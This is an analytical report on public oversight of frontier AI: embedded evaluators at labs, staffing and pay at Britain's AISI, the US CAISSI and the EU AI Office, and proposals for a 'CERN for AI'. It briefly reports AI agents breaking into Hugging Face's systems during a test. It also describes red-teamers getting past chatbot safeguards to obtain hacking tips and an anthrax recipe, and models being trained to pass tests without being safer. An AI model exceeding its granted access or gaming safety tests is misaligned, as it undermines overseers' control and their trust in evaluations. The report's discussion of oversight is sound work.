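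The most ambitious recent scheme for putting outsiders inside labs uses independent evaluators rather than officials. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators remain employed by another organisation, usually a non-profit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, well before any final version existed. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that safety depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by testing the model alone.

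Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's later criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include independence from the company and holding none of its equity.

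In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In November OpenAI made agreements covering METR and three other research groups, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
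| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

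The METR terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from documents reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It can complain to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

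Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, welcomes the OpenAI pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

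Staff may be reluctant to talk to evaluators anyway. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who have doubts about a model now have a reason not to share them with evaluators.

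### How much can an insider report?

METR has already published one study from inside a lab. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary by Bot Mutiny, reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, for a total of about half a person-year. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Outsiders could hardly have reached this estimate without internal data, so a small posting can produce useful knowledge.

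METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also said the study began before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it, so it isn't a test of the new terms.

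McCandlish's argument is a reasonable case against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a government office that can keep secrets. Currently, the people who learn most about a frontier lab from these postings work for METR or Apollo, and officials mostly read the same redacted reports as everyone else.

### What stays behind

Short postings can build lasting capacity if enough people stay on. Suppose an oversight office takes 30 one-year fellows every year, and 24% of them, the TechCongress rate, stay for another five years. Once the scheme is running steadily, the office will have 30 current fellows and 36 former ones in regular jobs. If only 5% stay, it will have seven or eight former fellows. An office that can't offer regular jobs will have none, and will have to train a new group from scratch every year. Short postings also leave less time for useful work,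 since a fellow who needs three months to learn the procedures and get a security clearance has only seven useful months in a ten-month posting.

Some of a fellow's work remains useful after she leaves. A well-drafted law stays in force, and colleagues can reuse a good set of questions for a lab. But such work goes out of date quickly in AI, and the fellow takes with her the tacit knowledge needed to tell when a test has become too easy or a definition no longer fits.

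On the present evidence, fellowships and secondments mostly supply advice and a small number of recruits. They would do more for oversight if governments had permanent technical staff for the visitors to teach, such as those at AI safety and security institutes. Governments could also require labs to accept one or two officials on each team of embedded evaluators and to give the institute the team's unredacted report. Institute staff could then compare findings from year to year, even after the whole original team had left.

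## Can public research institutions hire and keep AI researchers?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best available test of whether a government can build its own technical staff. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to the latest annual report of its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

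It is also well funded compared with similar bodies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its budget at about £66 million a year. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

### Hiring without a competition

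The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which is slow. AISI wanted people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 it raised the problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can exempt appointments from competition when the needs of the service justify it.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a limited number of people to certain kinds of role without a competition. AISI must put these people through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly to the commission. The pilot went well enough for the commission to raise AISI's allowance and offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

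But these exceptions give departments specialist skills only for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI research engineers, a senior research scientist and a chief information security officer, all on 24-month temporary appointments. So some important staff at AISI, a standing institution, have little more job security than a congressional fellow.

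If 100 technical staff all had two-year terms and nobody stayed on, AISI would have to replace 50 people a year. If half renewed at the end of each term, the average stay would be four years and AISI would have to replace 25 a year. Some staff have other kinds of contract, so the true figure is probably lower.

Security vetting also slows hiring and shrinks the pool. AISI's August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* requires a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. The rule can't be absolute across the institute, since a 25-year-old American leads its red team, but it makes hiring harder in a field where so many specialists are foreign.

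### One researcher, two offers

AISI advertises salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, a researcher gets a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which puts her outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, into her pension, bringing the total to roughly £167,000 a year.

Private pay is harder to document because companies rarely publish it. OpenAI was an early exception. It was still purely a non-profit in 2016, and its tax return for that year showed that it had paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year (about £1.13 million at $1.33 to the pound), excluding salary.

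A senior researcher who chose AISI over an average OpenAI stock award would therefore give up about £960,000 a year, or £1.9 million over a two-year term. The comparison is rough because a few huge awards pull up the average, employees can't always sell their shares, and most of OpenAI's staff work in California. But the average also includes people who aren't researchers, and a senior researcher probably gets more than they do. A London lab that offered only a third of the OpenAI average in stock, and no salary, would still pay more than twice the AISI package.

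The gap has probably widened, because the top of AISI's scale hasn't moved. JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team*, a copy of an AISI advertisement from April 2025, gives the same £145,000 maximum. The base salary at that level rose by £5,835 between the two advertisements and the allowance fell by the same amount, so the researcher's pension grew slightly but take-home pay did not.

AISI could afford to pay more. If all 100 technical staff received the top package, they would cost £16.7 million, about a quarter of the annual budget. The rest has to cover computing power, research grants and non-technical staff. Paying all 100 the OpenAI average would cost £96 million a year, more than the institute's whole budget, but paying it to ten exceptional people would add less than £10 million. The obstacle to higher pay is more likely political. For years British public bodies needed Treasury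 approval for most salaries of £150,000 or more, which may explain why the pay scale stops where it does, and few ministers would want to defend paying an official about six times as much as the prime minister.

AISI knows it has a problem with pay and retention. In mid-2026 it advertised for a "Pay and Reward Lead", on a salary of £44,620, to work on them, and called both top priorities for its director and chief technical officer.

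### Who joins, and who has left

Despite the pay, AISI has hired people frontier labs would want. AISI lists Jade Leung as its chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, turned down a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express.

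The pay gap may affect who can accept a job at a public institution. People who have already made money at a lab can afford to, and so can people in their twenties who have never earned a lab salary. It's hardest for mid-career researchers with mortgages and unvested shares.

The institute has found it harder to keep leaders than to find them. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, then replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute, but only as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In late November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Irving has left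 his post as chief scientist, though he still advises the institute.

Several of these people remained useful to the government. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In September, Leung became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Losing managers to the prime minister's office creates a staffing problem for the institute, but the government as a whole gains senior officials who know how to test a model.

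There are no published figures on how many ordinary technical staff leave each year or where they go. Such figures would be a much better measure of retention than the careers of a few leaders.

### What the staff can do

AISI's salaries pay for staff who can test a new model's hacking abilities quickly. Its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team builds simulated computer networks for models to attack, gives models hacking puzzles and tests frontier models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it might find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only non-American government body with access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, while a government that had to recruit a team first would have taken months.

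The red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. In another test, four specialists used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. AISI passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

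Tests like these take judgement as well as labour. A model that fails at a hacking task may be incapable of it, or the tester may have stopped too early. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see it fail, but one who pays for 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. AISI made a similar point in a July 2026 briefing, warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

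A testing body needs computing power as well as people. AISI offers recruits "ample compute" but gives no figure. The compute is probably ample for testing, which takes far less than training a frontier model from scratch. A researcher who wants to train one will have to work elsewhere.

### A centre without a director

The American equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and has tested unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

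CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year including benefits and an office, the whole sum would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. A bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the hearing FedScoop covered, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money, because the testers it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

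More money would not have prevented CAISI's leadership troubles. In April 2026 Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, head of CAISI's parent agency, has been acting director since July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

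Burns's removal could make recruiting harder. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a frontier lab. Sensible candidates will hesitate to apply if a past job at a company that the White House dislikes can end a career in government. The administration could have dealt with any real conflict of interest by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

The centre has also lost influence. In July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes. In August members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing its safety assessments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports further departures. Citing two unnamed former officials, it also says that the White House recently asked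 officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Either could happen, but for a researcher who values publishing, the job is worse than it was a year ago.

### Powers without many people

The European Union has the opposite problem from Britain. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand access to the most advanced general-purpose models and information about them. It can also order safety measures, take a model off the European market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue on companies that refuse to comply.

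The unit that does this work is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its staff at 36, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, puts it at 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the AI Office. These are probably three versions of the same number, but AP's wording could mean that the office is larger than the other two articles suggest.

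tportal adds that the unit struggled to recruit and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, just when it was preparing the rules. In January 2026 the European Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. That may matter less than it seems. Someone has to get requests for information through the Commission's procedures, and he can rely on specialists for the tests, if he can hire them. Eight think tanks have called for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

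| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) | AI Office model unit (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year before the new money | $10 million a year | 36 or 37 staff |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Two directors, after an interim one | Acting director since July | Permanent head since January, after about 18 months without one |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | By legal demand |
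| Power to restrict a model | None of its own | None of its own | Can order restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Of the three, the European unit would gain most from ten more good testers, because it can force a company to act on what they find. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Officials will learn little from such questions unless they can tell a complete answer from an evasive one.

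### Institutes for research

The three bodies above mainly test models and write standards or rules. Other publicly funded institutes do open-ended research, and some offer much more job security.

The best-known examples are in Canada, where the government committed C$125 million in 2017 to a national AI strategy built around three institutes, including Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Many of the institutes' leading researchers are professors employed mainly by universities. The strategy funds research chairs that give professors several years of research money, while the universities provide tenure, students and colleagues. Inria, France's national computing institute, offers more job security, because many of its researchers are civil servants with permanent posts. In Germany, the Max Planck Society gives its institute directors long-term funding and wide freedom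 to choose their projects.

None of these arrangements closes the pay gap, but they appeal to people who want to pick their own research questions for decades. It is hard to say how many researchers they have kept out of industry, since many who choose a university career would have done so without them.

Britain's Alan Turing Institute shows how quickly a public sponsor can change such a job. The government set it up in 2015, and its work included health and the environment. BusinessCloud reports that in 2025 the technology secretary warned the institute it could lose £100 million of public funding unless it turned towards defence, and that staff took a whistleblowing complaint to the charity regulator. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down (Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025)).

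In April 2026 the institute's main funder, UK Research and Innovation, demanded substantial changes. Its review praised the Turing's science but found weak strategy and poor value for money, according to the news site Arab 48. The criticism may be fair, and taxpayers are entitled to set priorities. But a climate modeller who accepted a lower salary for the freedom to model the climate has lost a benefit that helped make up for the lower salary.

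### Joint appointments

A professor with an offer from a company can sometimes keep her university post through a joint appointment, usually with a fixed share of her time for each employer. Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI research while remaining a professor at New York University. Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University and a member of Mila, led Facebook's laboratory in Montreal. Two directors at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen took part-time posts with Amazon when it opened a research centre nearby in 2017. Since 2019, French law has allowed public researchers to spend up to half their time with a company.

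Whether letting researchers work part-time at a company helps a university retain them depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a university lets a professor spend 80% of her time at a company, and that she would otherwise have either left completely or stayed full-time. The arrangement gives the university more of her time on average only if the chance that she would have left was above 80%. If she spends one day a week at the company, the chance need only be above 20%. Generous terms therefore make sense for the few people whom companies are about to hire away. If a university offers them to everyone, it mostly loses time from people who would have stayed full-time.

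A professor who joins a company but stays at the university one day a week can still supervise doctoral students, who may get access to the company's chips. This arrangement helps a public institution that hopes to hire those students, but it also lets the company identify the best of them early and compete for them. Both effects are hard to measure.

Joint appointments can also limit what people say. Geoffrey Hinton worked part-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, and from 2017 he was also the Vector Institute's chief scientific adviser. When he left Google, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how doing so affected the company.

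Sharing staff with a developer is a bad idea for a body that tests models. A tester who spends two days a week at OpenAI can't credibly judge OpenAI's next release, and her colleagues would have to keep rival companies' secrets from her. AISI could more easily share staff with universities, which would give those staff a secure job to return to when a 24-month appointment ends.

### What else keeps people

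In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he took his first government job, after ten years in machine learning, because he considered coordination important and short of resources. In *Reflections on AISI*, written when he left, he still recommends the institute, saying that its research feeds into policy unusually directly and that senior officials want to hear from its scientists. Both pieces are partly recruitment material, so they show what AISI believes will attract people more than what makes them stay, although Irving had little reason to keep praising the job after leaving it.

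AISI's strongest attraction for researchers may be access to unreleased models from more than one lab, though the labs can withdraw that access. An engineer at Anthropic can study Anthropic's unreleased models but not OpenAI's, while a tester at AISI may see both. Hardly any other job offers this to someone who wants to know whether a dangerous ability is common to all frontier models.

Freedom to publish helps AISI hire and keep researchers for now, because it publishes its research while many frontier labs have become more secretive. A government can easily end that freedom, as the American centre shows. A university professor's freedom to publish is more secure because no minister has to approve her papers, but she will rarely see an unreleased model.

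Job security is the cheapest of these for a government to improve. AISI can't offer £1 million a year, but ministers could make its best two-year appointees permanent through an open competition. Some researchers wouldn't care, because they expect to find work anywhere. A permanent post would matter more to people with families and to foreigners whose right to stay depends on a job.

### Independent of whom?

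The first safety argument for public institutions is that they are independent of commercial sponsors. A lab's own testers may be excellent, but the lab loses money if they delay a release. AISI's testers have no commercial sponsor and can compare rival companies' models. They can also work on problems no company would pay to solve, such as risks that fall mainly on people who never buy the product.

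But AISI depends on companies for access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not yet given the institute the pre-release access that the British government had announced. Relations have improved greatly since then, but access still depends on goodwill, so an evaluator may slightly soften a harsh finding about a company that will soon decide whether she sees its new model. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it tests.

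Public money doesn't remove this dependence. The British budget of October 2026 included £165 million for a separate programme on AI and biological threats. According to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access. If they provide the full amount, their contribution will be worth more than the government's.

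A legal right to test models, like the EU's, would protect AISI better than a larger budget. It would also make the institute less dependent on particular leaders who get on well with the labs.

The other worry is that public institutes will train people for the labs. Someone who has spent two years at AISI knows how to find a model's hidden abilities and break its safeguards, and a frontier lab would pay well for both skills. If she joins a lab's safety team, the public loses a tester but AI may be no less safe. But she could also use those skills to make the lab's next model more capable, and taxpayers would then have subsidised that work by training her.

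In either job, she also knows what the government tests for. Her new employer could use that knowledge to fix a dangerous fault before release, or to train a model that passes the tests without being any safer. AISI can limit the second use by changing its tests often and keeping some secret, but that requires experienced people who stay long enough to design new ones.

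## Would new public AI laboratories make AI safer?

AISI can test frontier models but lacks the computing power to train one. A "CERN for AI" would be a much larger public laboratory, usually run by several countries, with enough chips for ambitious experiments of its own. The name refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva where governments share the cost of particle accelerators. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the idea to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who wanted a well-funded international laboratory that would share its results with the world.

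People now use the name "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies five concepts of such a body and finds no consistent view of its purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts the proposals by purpose: training frontier models safely, using AI for public goods such as medical research, or learning to understand and control AI systems. Whether a new laboratory would make AI safer depends mostly on whether it trains frontier models.

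### Three plans

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed published plan. The laboratory's mission would be "trustworthy" general-purpose AI, but its design would also have to let it one day extend the abilities of the world's most advanced systems. At least a quarter of spending on staff and computing would go to foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model. The rest would go to scaling up promising methods, building applications and developing hardware. Many researchers would stay at their universities or companies and join programmes lasting five to seven years, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work.

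*CERN for AI*, an earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the same think tank, estimated a total cost of €31.5 billion over three years. About €24.5 billion of that would buy chips, networks and buildings, and €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership's main purpose would be to build frontier models so that members need not depend on American or Chinese ones. The "AI Safety Project" proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), however, would do only safety research, using models that companies agreed to share and its own computing power.

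| | Centre for Future Generations | Abecassis and colleagues | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Trustworthy AI, with frontier models in time | Frontier models, for members' independence, economies and security | Safety research |
| Members | EU countries and close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada; limited membership for others | Willing bridge powers | International, but not necessarily governments |
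| Budget | €31.5 billion over three years | No total; a leading training run could cost $6.6 billion in 2028 | No figure |
| Staff | 3,000 | No figure; a few core sites | No figure; leading experts |
| Computing power | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each with two AI chips | Members' data centres, pooled and expanded | Its own, plus access to companies' models |
| Publishing and security | Open release at first, then licences or remote access for riskier models; two security tiers | Members share findings; founders decide how to release models | Terms to agree with developers |

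A public institute could also do without large computers. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year to develop concepts for governing AI, as RAND once did for nuclear strategy.

### What governments have started

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a CERN-like AI research council in 2024. Her Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that connects existing laboratories, although EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a planned "CERN for AI". Its pilot gets €107 million, with another €600 million for access to large AI data centres, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific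 Research*. The pilot budget is about 0.3% of the think tank's €31.5 billion.

Most of the money for the RAISE pilot, €75 million, is for research networks and doctoral training, according to *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. The Government of Slovenia's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* describes one network that will apply AI to materials science. A separate call, which DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists at €17 million, funds research on AI itself. CORDIS's *Apply AI* justifies the call on grounds of European technological sovereignty. RAISE is therefore mainly a programme for science and competitiveness. It can change what academics work on and train new ones, but it gives few people a new employer.

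The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could grow into the research hub that the Centre has proposed. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, calls for a real European research centre now.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, have already trained a model, Apertus, which they released in September 2025. Unlike most companies that publish a model, they also released its training data, code and development process. CSCS provided over 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for Apertus and related science models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The wider Swiss AI Initiative involves more than 800 researchers and can use over 20 million GPU hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. That equals about 2,300 chips running continuously,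 or about three per researcher. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would provide about 130 newer chips per staff member.

The Swiss team released an improved version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026. CSCS (2026) describes the long-term goal as sovereign AI infrastructure, with regular updates. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* mentions a newsroom that chose the model because its journalists know what they are building on. Public use is still modest. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced 115,000 GPU hours for running the first version, enough to run 13 chips for a year. The main safety benefit is that any researcher can trace a model's faults to its training data. But Apertus is far less capable than the leading models, so studying it reveals little about the most dangerous abilities.

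The American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Energy Department must connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories, which employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. It set a target of demonstrating the system on at least one scientific challenge by August 2026. The Argonne laboratory near Chicago plans a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The mission's stated aims are faster science, energy dominance and national security. National laboratory staff help AI companies check whether models reveal nuclear secrets, but that work predates the mission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are partners in Genesis, so the government is working with the frontier labs' models instead of building a rival to them.

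LawZero shows how researchers can work independently of both companies and governments. Yoshua Bengio launched this non-profit in Montreal in June 2025, with some 15 researchers and about $30 million from donors. They are developing a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but does not pursue goals. The system could block another AI's action if it estimated that the risk of harm was too high. LawZero needed no treaty or public pay scale, and it could make safety its only purpose from the start. But donors can stop giving, and $30 million buys very little computing power. Bengio also co-wrote the bridge-power plan, so he evidently doesn't see a small safety institute as a substitute for a large public developer.

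### Would researchers leave frontier labs?

Juijn and colleagues budget an average of €500,000 a year for each member of staff. That is less than half of OpenAI's average stock award in 2025, which excludes salary. But the laboratory could spend €2 million each on 300 senior researchers and still have about €333,000 for each of the other 2,700 staff. The €2 million would be a serious offer to a researcher who also cared about the laboratory's mission, if the member governments were willing to defend spending that much.

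New public AI laboratories may struggle to hire even if they can set their own employment terms. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a "joint undertaking", an EU legal form that allows this. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, has the same legal form but chose to restrict its pay and whom it could hire. By the end of 2023 it had only 36 staff, which it blamed on a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists.

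Computing power might attract researchers more than salary does. Juijn and colleagues think many academics joined companies because universities couldn't give them enough chips. They planned for 200,000 GB200 units, which were meant to match the leading companies by 2026, but they also reported that Google had already ordered at least 400,000.

The cost of matching the leading laboratories also rises quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost 1.9 times as much each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a laboratory that opened two years late would need about €88 billion for chips and buildings to reach the same relative position, instead of €24.5 billion. They warn that such projections are unreliable, but most of the other forecasts they cite are higher. A public laboratory could probably offer more computing power than any university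 but less than a frontier lab, so it would appeal more to professors than to people who train the largest models.

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that bridge powers could "call home" a large share of them. The count is based on a Google Scholar list of people who label their field "machine learning". It includes researchers who already work in a bridge power, and others who left one decades ago and may not want to return. If 50 of the 87 work in the United States and go home at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found for Chinese researchers, the laboratory would gain five people in about six years.

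A new public laboratory in Europe would have a better chance of recruiting researchers who are still there than those who have left. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there. The laboratory would therefore probably recruit mostly from European universities and companies, such as the French developer Mistral, and do little to slow the American labs.

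CERN's staffing gives the plan only limited support. Juijn and colleagues say CERN employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists, which can't be right if "employs" has its usual meaning. CERN has roughly 2,700 staff, most of them engineers, technicians and administrators. About 12,000 visiting scientists use its machines, but their own universities and institutes pay them. CERN does show that thousands of researchers will work at a shared facility without changing employers, but because no company runs a rival collider, it isn't evidence that a public body can outbid private ones.

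Chatham House notes that CERN let its members do science on a scale no single country could have reached. In AI, some companies have already reached that scale. CERN agreed in October 2026 to develop a physics model with one of them, Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

### If the laboratory does only safety research

A safety-only laboratory would avoid adding a developer to the race, but it would need capable models to study. If companies lent it their latest models, it would depend on their goodwill, as AISI does. It could also use models whose weights are public. Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that these trail the best closed models by more than six months, and in another that some trail by only three. A delay of a few months is tolerable for research on general methods of controlling models, but developers may stop publishing weights as models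 become more dangerous.

The gain also depends on where the laboratory's researchers come from. Suppose it hires 750 safety researchers, a quarter of the staff in the Brussels plan, and 500 of them would have done equally useful safety work elsewhere. The world then gains 250 safety researchers. If companies also cut 250 safety posts because the public is paying for the research, the net gain is zero.

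*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises this danger and suggests giving companies' safety researchers joint appointments. That seems sensible here because a research laboratory doesn't have to approve anyone's next release, so its staff would have fewer conflicts of interest than AISI's testers. The same paper warns that joint safety research can spread technology with dangerous uses, and recommends strict rules on membership and information security.

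A laboratory shared by several countries might also produce findings that more governments trust. Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, compares local, national and international bodies and concludes that an international one is best suited to research on AI risks.

### If it trains frontier models too

The Brussels laboratory would reserve a quarter of its resources for foundational research, so it would probably do far more safety work than LawZero. Some of that research would also make models more capable, since the category includes work on better reasoning. In Gan's model, safety work does ten times as much good as the same amount of capability work does harm, so a new laboratory would reduce risk as long as more than about 9% of its effort went to safety. The Brussels plan would pass this threshold even if only half of its foundational research counted as safety work.

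However, that ratio is for small changes at existing labs and leaves out the extra racing that a new competitor would provoke. A public laboratory that stayed a year or two behind would put less pressure on the leaders, but Abecassis and colleagues want theirs to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it.

Another frontier developer also gives thieves another target, and if a spy stole a public laboratory's best model, a rival would gain a system built with public money. Juijn and colleagues propose protecting sensitive work well enough to stop criminal gangs and, at the higher end, most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. They would not initially try to stop those hackers' top-priority operations, though they accept that the laboratory might need to later.

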